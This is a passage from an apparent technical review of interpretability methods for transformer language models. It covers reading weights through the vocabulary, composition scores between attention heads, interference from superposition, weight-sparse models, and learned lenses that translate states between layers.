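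Much of their evidence consists of examples from GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. In some attention heads, the top token pairs concerned topics such as geography or gender. For MLPs, they drew examples from neurons whose input and output vectors shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens. Only about 5% of neurons meet that condition, so these examples don't show how readable a typical neuron is.

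They also ran the model on 60 film reviews and compared the top tokens of each state with those of the parameter vectors most active in that layer. The overlap was larger than with a randomly chosen state. This is weak evidence that the tokens are meaningful, because a state contains the output vectors that the layer has just added. The state and those vectors would share top entries under almost any projection, even with a random matrix in place of $W_U$.

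A more informative experiment fine-tuned the last three layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 to classify reviews as positive or negative, then projected the weight changes onto the vocabulary. Changes in the matrices that read from the residual stream often had top tokens such as "amazing" and "masterpiece", but changes in the matrices that write to it gave no such words. This may be because the fine-tuned model ended in a new classifier instead of the unembedding matrix, so the writing matrices no longer had to use the vocabulary's directions.

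Dar and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They projected each copy's weights with its own embedding matrix, correlated the projected vectors between the copies, and averaged the absolute correlations for every pair of layers. They then matched each layer in one copy to one layer in the other to maximise the total of these averages. For every type of weight, layers mostly matched the layer with the same number, but the matches looked random without the projection.

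Early weights must therefore have a stable relation to the vocabulary. But they may not be readable as words, because two models whose directions drifted in the same way would match equally well. When Dar and colleagues used the vocabulary to carry states from GPT-2 medium into the fine-tuned layers of the smaller model, only three of 11 runs beat chance, reaching about 70% accuracy on a two-way choice with states from the top layers.

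### Singular vectors of weight matrices

A single neuron may not be the right unit to project. The singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler ones, each of which reads one direction and writes another:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, a_i b_i^T$$

Each singular value $s_i$ gives the strength of its term. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) credit Millidge and Black (2022) with projecting these directions onto the vocabulary and using a language model to interpret the top tokens.

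Millidge and Black also labelled 960 directions from the MLP input matrices of GPT-2 medium by hand. They accepted a direction if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens shared a theme. The accepted share rose almost steadily with depth, and in about the first five layers most directions had no theme. When GPT-3 labelled directions in three sizes of GPT-2, it reported themes for about 40–50% of them in early layers and 80–90% in late ones. The early figure is probably too high because GPT-3 tended to report themes that weren't there. Random matrices, the baseline, produced no themes.

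A blurred list of tokens can also come from the decomposition itself. If two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the matrix can rotate their directions into each other, which mixes two clean concepts. *Small Singular Values Matter* finds that training also leaves structure among the smallest singular values, so looking only at the largest misses some of it. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* revives the approach for MLP weights, as a way to avoid training sparse autoencoders.

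### Attention heads as tables of word pairs

Singular vectors show what a head reads and writes, but Elhelo and Geva wanted to know which input leads to which output. Their method, MAPS, computes for each head

$$M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E$$

The entry for output token $t$ and input token $s$ is how much the head directly raises $t$'s score when it attends to the bare embedding of $s$. To test for a relation such as country to capital, MAPS checks how often the right answer is among the head's top 10 outputs for a list of known pairs (top 25 for Llama models, which have larger vocabularies). A head counts as implementing the relation if it succeeds on at least 15% of pairs, a threshold chosen partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads.

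Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in six models. They compared each head's score with the head's actual output, also projected with $W_U$, on prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations when the head attended only to the word itself. This agreement shows that a word's state often affects heads in much the same way as its bare embedding would, which is evidence against large drift on the reading side. It can't show that the projected tokens are what the head contributes to the final prediction, because both scores use $W_U$.

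They also removed the heads that scored highest on a relation, up to 150 of them in most models, and measured the accuracy of the model's answers. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | All heads | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removing the relation's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
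| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |

This is the best evidence that readings from weights can identify what components do, because the test covers both direct and mediated paths. It applies mainly to middle and upper layers, where MAPS found most of the relations.

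The same trend appeared when they looked for each head's function without a list of relations. They took the 30 tokens whose embeddings a head's matrix stretched most, listed the top five outputs for each, and asked GPT-4o whether the pairs had anything in common. GPT-4o found a pattern in 60–96% of heads in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, but only 20–60% in the early and last layers. People who checked its answers agreed in 80% of cases about whether there was a pattern.

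Drift away from the unembedding's directions would explain the low rate in early layers, but not in the last layers, whose output goes almost directly to $W_U$. In those last layers, the states may have moved too far from the embeddings for $W_E$ to be the right input, or the heads may be doing something other than promoting words. Geva and colleagues found such behavior in some upper-layer neurons, whose output vectors promote very unlikely tokens. They suggest that these vectors preserve a prediction the model has already made.

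### Models in which the logit lens fails

The logit lens works much worse on some model families than on GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* shows a prompt on which GPT-Neo-2.7B gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token is often the input token in more than half the layers.

Only the GPT-Neo result looks like drift. If the lens returns the input token, the state probably still has a large component that the unembedding maps to that token, so that component's direction can't have moved far. The lens fails to predict the next token because the state still mostly represents the current one. If the layers used different directions, one would expect nonsense like GPT-Neo's, although a missing constant or a few outlier dimensions could also cause it.

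The tuned lens paper also measures whether the logit lens favours certain tokens regardless of context. Let $\bar p(w)$ be the probability that the model gives token $w$, averaged over many positions in many texts, and $\bar q^{\,l}(w)$ the same average for the logit lens at layer $l$. The bias is

$$D_{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \bar q^{\,l}) = \sum_w \bar p(w) \log_2 \frac{\bar p(w)}{\bar q^{\,l}(w)}$$

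The logit lens has a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, so it underestimates token probabilities by a factor of 16 to 32 on a geometric average weighted by $\bar p$. For comparison, the bias of Pythia 160M's predictions relative to those of Pythia 12B is 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens removes much of the logit lens's bias.

This isn't a direct measure of the error in weight readings, because part of the bias may come from the constant that later layers would have added, which affects the scores of a state but not those of a weight vector. Weight readings have a similar problem, because tokens with long embedding vectors tend to get extreme scores whichever weight vector is being read. Elhelo and Geva avoid this by first choosing the tokens whose embeddings a head stretches most relative to their original length. In GPT-2 XL, the token pairs they get this way barely overlap with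 the highest-scoring pairs.

### Other reasons for meaningless tokens

A weight vector can produce meaningless tokens even if no direction has drifted. An early neuron might detect that the text is inside a quotation and write this along a direction that only later neurons read. The direction could keep its meaning across layers even if the unembedding matrix doesn't map it to meaningful tokens. Elhelo and Geva favour this kind of explanation, suggesting that early layers compute general-purpose features for later ones. In that case, a virtual weight between the two neurons would be correct, and only the vocabulary reading would fail. Lee and colleagues' Query Lens can help distinguish this case from drift, since it includes the later layers' responses.

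The vocabulary may also lack a token for what the weight represents. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Readout Prism* that single tokens are both too coarse and too fine. The word "bug" has one row in the unembedding matrix for both insects and software faults, while synonyms and translations have separate rows, which obscures their shared meaning. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the rows, so that each row becomes a sum of a few shared features, and report a score as contributions from features instead of tokens.

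In Qwen3.5-2B, eight features per sense were enough to identify the intended meaning of an ambiguous word in a text with 90% balanced accuracy over 20 words, compared with 41% when the training labels were shuffled. He and colleagues decompose the scores of states, but the scores of a weight vector are also linear, so the same features could describe it. These features couldn't help with information that has no connection to the vocabulary, such as a token's position in the text.

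### Splitting a neuron into several readings

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and a single list of top tokens mixes them. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, separate the concepts without running the model on any text. They start from the observation that neurons with one clear concept tend to give a few tokens extreme scores, which shows up as high kurtosis. Their method, ROTATE, looks for a direction $v$ that has this property but stays close to the neuron's weight vector $w$, by minimising

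$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(W_U v)\big) + 1 - \frac{w \cdot v}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It then masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector.

To check a direction found in an input vector, a language model described it, and another prompt produced texts that did or didn't fit the description. The direction passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the texts that fitted. The table gives the share that passed, for 100 random neurons per layer:

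| Method | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Best sparse autoencoder baseline | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

On Gemma, taking the top tokens of $W_U w$ in successive groups did no better than chance. So a weight may still be readable in terms of words even if its list of top tokens looks meaningless. However, these scores don't come from the weights alone, because the descriptions used both each direction's top tokens and texts that activated it. One of the autoencoder baselines also used activating texts.

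Layer 4 of Gemma did as well as layer 18, an apparent exception to the trend with depth. These were input vectors, though, and Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the layer 4 vectors act on states that are probably still close to that matrix's directions. In a wider comparison, ROTATE beat the random baseline at all depths in both models, with the largest gains in middle and late layers.

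Avrahamy and colleagues inserted output vectors into a prompt that makes the model repeat the prompt's last item, and recorded which words it produced. When they removed one of ROTATE's directions from a vector, that direction's top tokens appeared 87–90% less often, while removing a different direction made them slightly more frequent. The result also held at Gemma's layer 4, so the model can recover words from at least some early output vectors.

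### Predicting where steering works

Untranslated projections also predict the results of interventions. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured how often the logit lens gives the correct next token at each layer and compared this with the effect of steering at that layer. The steering vector was the difference between the average states for prompts with one answer and for prompts with another.

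Across 24 families of simple prompts, the logit lens's best accuracy predicted the largest effect of steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Both quantities increase with depth, so Billa also compared layers within five broader families while controlling for depth, and still found a correlation of 0.51.

The lens is applied to activations, but one of the results is close to reading weights. When a steering vector was projected with the lens, the target token's score predicted how much adding the vector raised that token's probability, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 in three models. A neuron's output vector is also a direction that the model adds to the residual stream, so its projection should be informative in the same layers.

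Those layers are late. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens had zero accuracy on all five broader families up to layer 15, and steering at the middle layer did little or nothing. But a small trained network could recover most of the answers from the states at layer 15, and Billa concludes that the model already represents them there in a nonlinear form.

The trained network may instead have computed some answers itself, since it answered every geography question correctly while the model answered only 60% correctly. Either way, a linear change of basis explains only part of the logit lens's failure, because a tuned lens found the answers just two to five layers earlier.

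## Do products of weights from distant layers describe real connections?

A virtual weight between two components doesn't involve the vocabulary, so it can describe a real connection even in early layers, where a neuron's top tokens are often meaningless. Researchers have used virtual weights to look for circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together, and have tested some of the connections they found by intervening on the running model.

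### Composition scores

Between two attention heads, the virtual weight is a matrix with $d^2$ entries. Elhage and colleagues reduce it to a single number, the composition score. If the earlier head writes with the matrix $W$ and the later head reads with the matrix $R$, the score is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

$W$ is always the earlier head's output-value matrix, while $R$ depends on which part of the later head's work the earlier head affects:

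| Kind of composition | $R$ | What the earlier head affects |
|---|---|---|
| Query | $W_{QK}^T$ | What the later head looks for |
| Key | $W_{QK}$ | Which positions match what it looks for |
| Value | $W_{OV}$ | What information it moves |

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) shows that $C^2$ is a weighted average of the squared cosines between the directions the earlier head writes and those the later head reads. The weights are larger for directions the heads write or read strongly. If one of the matrices is rotated at random, the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$, so chance level for $C$ is about 0.036 in the smallest GPT-2, where $d$ is 768. For two neurons, the same formula gives the absolute value of the cosine between one neuron's output vector and the other's input vector.

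### Induction heads

Composition scores had their first success with induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" appears again later, an induction head at the second "Harry" attends to "Potter" and raises that token's score. It finds "Potter" through key composition. A previous-token head in an earlier layer writes into the stream at "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry", and the induction head matches this information against the current token.

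In a two-layer model with attention but no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found high key composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The second-layer heads attended to the right positions even in repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are no help. A high score shows only that the product is large, so the researchers also checked what the product does. The matrix

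$$W_E^T\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}\, W_E$$

has an entry for each pair of tokens, which measures how strongly the later head matches the current token to a position that follows the other token. A head that looks for repeats should give high scores to pairs of identical tokens, which tends to make the matrix's eigenvalues positive. For the induction heads, they were overwhelmingly positive.

The researchers later found that a software bug had made their diagram show a quantity other than the composition score. The corrected scores still show the connection to the previous-token head, but the model has more composition than they had thought. Two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

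This model has nothing between its two attention layers, so drift can't affect the result. The connection also appears in deeper models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that heads with the induction attention pattern have higher key composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers do.

### Channels with one or two dimensions

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) applied the score to a circuit in the smallest GPT-2 that other researchers had already mapped by experiment. The circuit helps the model complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". A duplicate-token head in layer 3 detects that "John" has appeared twice. Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 use this signal to make a mover head in layer 9 attend less to "John", so that it copies "Mary"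 instead.

Heads known to communicate in this circuit didn't reliably have higher composition scores than random heads. Merullo and colleagues then split each writing matrix into its singular components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another, and scored the components separately. In one inhibition head, one of the 64 components had a composition score with the mover head five standard deviations above the average. The duplicate-token head communicated with the inhibition heads mainly through two components.

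Wang's formula explains why the whole-matrix score can miss such a channel. Let $q_k$ be component $k$'s share of the sum of the writing matrix's squared singular values, and let $C_k$ be that component's own score. Then

$$C^2 = \sum_k q_k\, C_k^2$$

If one of a head's 64 equally strong components scores 0.32 and the rest score 0.036, the chance level, the whole head scores only 0.054. This small increase over chance is easy to overlook because most pairs of heads in a trained model already differ from chance.

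Interventions confirmed that these channels affect the mover head's attention. Merullo and colleagues measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the wrong one. Removing the highest-scoring component from one inhibition head at a time generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, though it had little effect for one of the four heads. Replacing an inhibition head's output with a multiple of the component's output vector could switch the mover head's attention between the names. The vector's sign determined whether attention shifted away from the first or the second name in the sentence, whichever names they were.

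They also swapped the channel's values between pairs of nearly identical prompts. This reduced the model's average preference for the correct name by 97.5%, and the model gave the other name in 35% of cases. A vector trained to change the answer did only somewhat better, reducing the preference by 111.5% and producing the other name in 45.1% of cases.

In another task, the model saw a list of objects, then the same list with one missing, and had to name the missing one. Setting three of the inhibition components according to the answer's position in the list raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%.

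The method was less successful at finding new connections. Four heads outside the known circuit had components that scored highly with the mover head. Merullo and colleagues tested the strongest, a head in layer 8, by adding a large multiple of its output vector to the stream. On average, the mover head's attention changed slightly in the expected direction, but the results were inconsistent between examples. A high component score is therefore a good reason to test for a connection experimentally, but isn't enough to establish one.

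The previous-token head that feeds GPT-2's induction heads had no outstanding component. Yet Wang, who scored whole matrices, found that this head had the highest key composition with each of the five induction heads. Both results would make sense if this connection uses more directions than the one carrying the inhibition signal, because whole-matrix scores are better at finding connections that use many directions, and component scores at finding those that use few. An induction head has to recognise any repeated token, which probably takes many directions, whereas the inhibition signal only has to indicate which of two names to avoid.

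### A map of every connection

Wang computed the score for every pair of heads, neurons, embeddings and unembedding in seven models. In randomly initialised models, only 2–3% of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations above chance, and a similarly small share scored that far below it. In the trained models, 70–89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance in either direction. Many pairs scored below chance, which means the later head reads from directions that the earlier head writes little to.

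The strongest scores divided GPT-2's heads into five groups, one of which had 30 heads and included all five induction heads. Wang replaced the outputs of these 30 heads with their averages, which removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated random tokens. Doing the same to random groups of 30 heads spread over the same layers removed a median of 1.9%. Replacing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%.

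Wang also found that strong connections became more common with distance, with roughly double the rate for the most distant heads. We would expect the opposite if distant layers used unrelated bases. However, Wang counted a pair as connected if it stood out from other pairs the same number of layers apart, and a strong pair stands out more easily when the typical pair is weak. The result therefore shows only that some distant heads are strongly coupled.

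The comparison with chance is better evidence. The heads in GPT-2's first layer mostly couple more weakly than chance with heads in the next seven layers, but couple strongly with those in the last two. Neurons also read the embedding matrix more strongly with depth. The share of neurons that read it more strongly than chance exceeds the share that read it less strongly than chance by 8 percentage points in the first layer and 88 in the last. Part of this could come from a single direction that all token embeddings share, because the score doesn't subtract the embeddings' average. But if the first and last layers had unrelated bases, nearly all of these scores would be at chance.

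Wang also used the weights, along with activations in Pythia models, to choose two directions that many heads share and that are related to position in the text. Deleting both from the stream at every layer removed 82–96% of the copying ability in six models. The loss on ordinary text also rose, by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 in Pythia models (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the deletion damaged the Pythia models far too broadly to show that these directions are specific to copying.

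### Direct effect and net effect

With more layers in between, $RW$ still gives the exact direct effect, apart from normalisation, but the net effect can be very different, as in the two-dimensional example.

The interventions in GPT-2 give little evidence about how often this happens over long distances. The inhibition heads are only one or two layers before the mover head. The duplicate-token head is further from the heads that read it, but Merullo and colleagues tested that channel by adding its vector to the stream just before the inhibition heads. The test shows that those heads read the direction, but not whether a vector written in layer 3 reaches them unchanged. Wang replaced the outputs of 30 heads at once, which doesn't isolate the effect of any single product. Wang also notes that the map shows potential connections, not what passes along them.

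To test one connection, a researcher changes the earlier head's output in two runs. In the first run, the layers in between keep their original outputs, so the change in what the later head reads is the direct effect. In the second, those layers recompute their outputs, so the change is the total effect. If the two effects are similar, the virtual weight is a good guide to the net effect on those inputs.

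### Interference

Superposition, like drift, can make a virtual weight misleading. A model in superposition represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This works as long as few features are active at once, but the overlap creates nonzero virtual weights between unrelated features.

For example, a model could represent five features in two dimensions, with directions spaced evenly around a circle. If a later layer has five neurons, each with one of these directions as its input vector, then each neuron has a virtual weight of 1 with its own feature, 0.31 with the two neighbouring features and −0.81 with the other two. If the neurons use ReLU and subtract 0.31 from their inputs, a single active feature activates only its own neuron. Twenty of the 25 virtual weights therefore have no effect on the neurons' outputs when one feature is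 active at a time. When two features that aren't neighbours are both fully active, their own neurons don't fire and the neuron between them does, even though the feature directions are the same in both layers.

Olah and colleagues studied interference weights in small networks trained to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. They considered defining an interference weight either as the difference between the observed weight and the one an uncompressed model would have, or as a weight whose removal doesn't increase the loss. When they trained a second network from a different random seed, the useful weights were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

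In that network, the useful weights were mostly larger than the interference weights, so a size threshold could separate them. In a harder version, the network had to imitate a random sparse circuit with 128 features in 16 dimensions. The sizes of the two kinds of weight then overlapped, so no threshold worked. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was the main reason Anthropic turned to attribution graphs, which describe one prompt at a time.

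### A one-layer language model

Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a transformer trained on real text. Their model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalisation. Because each of its MLP neurons responds to several concepts, the researchers described the MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then multiplied the weights along every path between tokens, positions, features and logits, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

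They scored these weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. Let $a$ be the vector of changes that the weight makes to the logits and $p$ the model's output probabilities. Then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

where the average is over about 537 million tokens of training text. This approximates the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, it becomes

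$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right]$$

A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if the model gives its target token a probability near zero whenever the source is active.

Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative value. For the same kind of weight, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\right]$$

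where $t$ is the token that actually comes next and $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if $j$ is that token and 0 otherwise.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has reached "IN" and correctly predicts "E". The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the logits is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the last term of the formula is always zero. The logarithm is negative for a positive weight, so the weight makes the prediction slightly worse every time "IN" appears. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the token's most effective weights, because other paths suppress "utions". When the weights from "IN" are sorted by effectiveness, "T" comes first and "E" second, both plausible continuations in capitalised text.

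Virtual weights were helpful for some features and misleading for others. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones favoured pieces of Chinese characters, but for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, they favoured Arabic script.

Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights increased the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by 0.07. Removing weights by size instead increased the loss much more. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones.

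The model was still far from readable. Keeping 30% of 331 million weights leaves about 100 million, and nearly half the weights in the sample were helpful on average. If the benefits add up, keeping only the most helpful 2.4% would preserve 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about eight million weights for a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues think choosing better features is more likely to help than finding a better way to score weights.

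### Drift or interference?

A single layer leaves little room for a gradual change of basis, but the largest virtual weights can be misleading even there. A meaningless virtual weight between distant layers of a deep model is therefore not, by itself, evidence of drift. The two problems tend to have different symptoms:

| | Drift | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | Misses a real connection | Shows a connection that does nothing useful |
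| Distance between layers | More layers allow a larger error | Occurs even with no layer in between |
| Effect of a linear translation | Can restore a missing connection | Can't give the features more dimensions |

Drift can also produce false connections when a later layer reuses an earlier layer's direction to represent something different, and interference can partly cancel a useful weight.

An error of the kind that drift causes also arises in interpreting the one-layer model. One transcoder feature is active on newline characters in lists of code declarations, but its largest positive virtual weights come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant sum. Across the texts examined, the input through attention fell by 0.993 for each unit that the direct input rose. The virtual weights are exact,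 but an analyst who relied on them alone would naturally conclude that the feature depends on position, which is wrong because it ignores the path through attention.

So the study leaves open whether drift matters in deep models, where many more layers can respond to a written vector. But its results mean that anyone who blames drift for a misreading of the weights should first rule out interference, for example by checking whether equally misleading weights occur between neighbouring layers.

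### Normalisation

Turner and colleagues' model has no normalisation, so rescaling can't be the cause of its misleading weights. Rescaling also doesn't change the composition score, because the score doesn't depend on overall scale. The learned scale of each coordinate does change the score, so an analyst has to fold that scale into the reading matrix first.

Baroni and colleagues' GPT-2 models have a constant divisor, so any difference between the direct effect calculated from the weights and the total effect must come from mediated paths. They would therefore be good models for measuring effectiveness and helpfulness at greater depth, up to 48 layers, although measuring so many virtual weights would take a lot of compute.

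### Filtering by co-activation

Helpfulness takes too much compute to calculate for every virtual weight in a large model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model released in 2024, Anthropic's researchers used statistics that need less compute, based on which features are active together. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several layers. Many of the virtual weights went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they connect were never active at the same time.

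The simplest of these statistics is expected residual attribution. It multiplies the virtual weight $V$ from a source feature to a target feature by the source's average contribution when the target is active. If $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and the target, it is

$$V\;\mathbb{E}\left[a_s\,\mathbf{1}_{a_t>0}\right]$$

A target-weighted version gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

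$$V\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[a_s\, a_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[a_t\right]}$$

Both statistics reduce the weight between features that rarely occur together. In the one-layer model, a variant of expected attribution gave results similar to those from effectiveness, which supports using such statistics in larger models.

They give no credit to an inhibitory connection that switches its target off, because the target's activation is then zero. Turner and colleagues' effectiveness measure avoids this by computing what the target's activation would have been without the weight. This matters for the newline feature, whose most effective inputs include negative weights that stop it from responding to other whitespace.

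Co-activation statistics also can't correct for drift. They multiply each virtual weight by a factor, so a virtual weight of zero stays zero however often the two features occur together.

The reason for reading weights was to describe the model on every input, and all these filters lose part of that benefit. A filter based on training text can discard a weight that matters only on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. They think it is probably safe to ignore these weights when studying a model's alignment, but say that this needs serious scrutiny.

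### Models trained with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a model in which most weights are forced to zero, as Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). If each neuron reads and writes only a few coordinates of the stream, most pairs of neurons share no coordinates, so their virtual weight is exactly zero. For instance, if a random 1% of weights are nonzero and the stream has 1,000 dimensions, about 90% of the virtual weights between neurons are zero. Leo Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity guarantees sparse interactions with no interference weights.

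Gao and colleagues pruned each model down to the smallest circuit that could still perform a given task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models with a similar loss. Deleting only the circuit's nodes from a sparse model severely reduced the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Individual weights are also easier to explain in sparse models. Besides the comparison with Pythia-70m, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and training text. Their descriptions held up on new text for 9.6% of the nonzero weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. The test shows when a weight matters but doesn't establish what it computes.

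A model with sparse weights can still re-encode a feature, because a neuron can read it from one coordinate and write it to another. But with so few connections, an analyst has a better chance of following the mediated path by hand. Rotating the residual stream would destroy the sparsity, so individual coordinates also have a meaning that they mostly lack in ordinary models.

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits researchers extract by pruning don't match the model's actual computations. Pruning looks for a small set of parts that can do the task, but the full model may do it differently. Drori's objection applies to the pruned circuits, so the sparse model's complete set of virtual weights could still be accurate.

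The other obstacle is the expense of training and running sparse models, which, according to the announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, will probably keep the method from ever producing a frontier model directly. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with linear maps called bridges that convert the states of one into those of the other. The training requires predictions to remain good when some layers come from the sparse model and others from the dense one. An analyst could then read the sparse model's weights to learn about the dense one, but the explanation would depend on whether the bridges translate faithfully.

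## Can a learned affine map translate one layer's states into another's?

Gao and colleagues' bridges translate between two models. The same kind of map can translate between two layers of one model, and training data is plentiful because every run of the model produces matching states at all layers. It is harder to tell whether a translated state shows what the earlier layer represented or something the map computed.

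### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, by Nora Belrose and colleagues, adds a learned constant $b_l$ to the state at each layer, in place of the average output of later layers that the logit lens leaves out. A constant can't correct for directions that have moved, so the lens also multiplies the state by a learned $d \times d$ matrix $A_l$:

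$$q^l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(A_l\, x^l + b_l)\big)$$

The matrix and the constant together form the translator for layer $l$. Belrose and colleagues call the matrix $A_l$ a change of basis, but it need not be a rotation or even invertible, so it can also discard directions and turn one feature into another.

Training leaves the model itself fixed. At each position in a text, let $p$ be the model's final distribution over the next token. The translator is adjusted to minimise the average KL divergence between $p$ and the lens's distribution:

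$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q^l)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q^l(w)}\right]$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the token that actually comes next, so predicting the correct token when the model doesn't will not reduce the lens's training loss.

Training starts from $A_l = I$ and $b_l = 0$, where the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens. It takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million tokens. Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on a machine with eight Nvidia A40 GPUs. Reusing the model's unembedding matrix means that each layer of the largest GPT-2 needs only a translator with 2.6 million parameters, instead of a new unembedding matrix with 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembedding matrices needed more training and often gave worse predictions.

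Translators still need many parameters in wide models, because the size of $A_l$ grows with the square of $d$. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, restrict the matrix to the identity plus a correction of rank 64, which depends on only 64 directions of the state. In a stream with 8,192 dimensions, this reduces a translator from 67 million parameters to about one million. They trained 482 translators for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, covering the inputs and outputs of attention and MLP steps as well as the residual stream.

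### Fitting the later state itself

At about the same time as the tuned lens, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, proposed a map from any layer $l$ to any later layer $m$. They ran the model on 9,000 sentences from Wikipedia, took the states at one random position in each, and used linear regression to find the matrix that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert A\, x_i^l - x_i^m \rVert^2$$

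| | Tuned lens | Regression map |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model's final prediction | The state at a chosen later layer |
| Error measure | KL divergence | Squared distance |
| Constant term | Yes | No |
| Training | Gradient descent | Least squares |

In stitching terms, the regression map is direct matching and the tuned lens is task-loss matching. The regression map has to reproduce the whole final state, including parts that no later component reads, while the tuned lens only has to reproduce what affects token probabilities. The regression map's lack of a constant term may matter little, because its matrix can produce one from any coordinate of the state that is large and nearly constant.

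In the 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT, Yom Din and colleagues compared their map with leaving the state unchanged. The map explained more of the variation in the later state throughout both networks. In BERT, the unchanged state was useless as an estimate for most pairs of layers. They also translated states to the last layer and checked how often the top token matched the model's own top token. Up to layer 44 of GPT-2, the map's match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than the logit lens's. In the early layers, the map's match rate was between 28% and 45%.

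Yom Din and colleagues also tested whether middle layers can use translated states. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they alternated between the map and the model's own blocks, so that real blocks received translated states as input. Some of these combinations predicted the model's output better than running the same number of blocks and then using the map to skip to the end. This suggests that middle layers can usefully process translated states, although they may not process them exactly as they would the originals.

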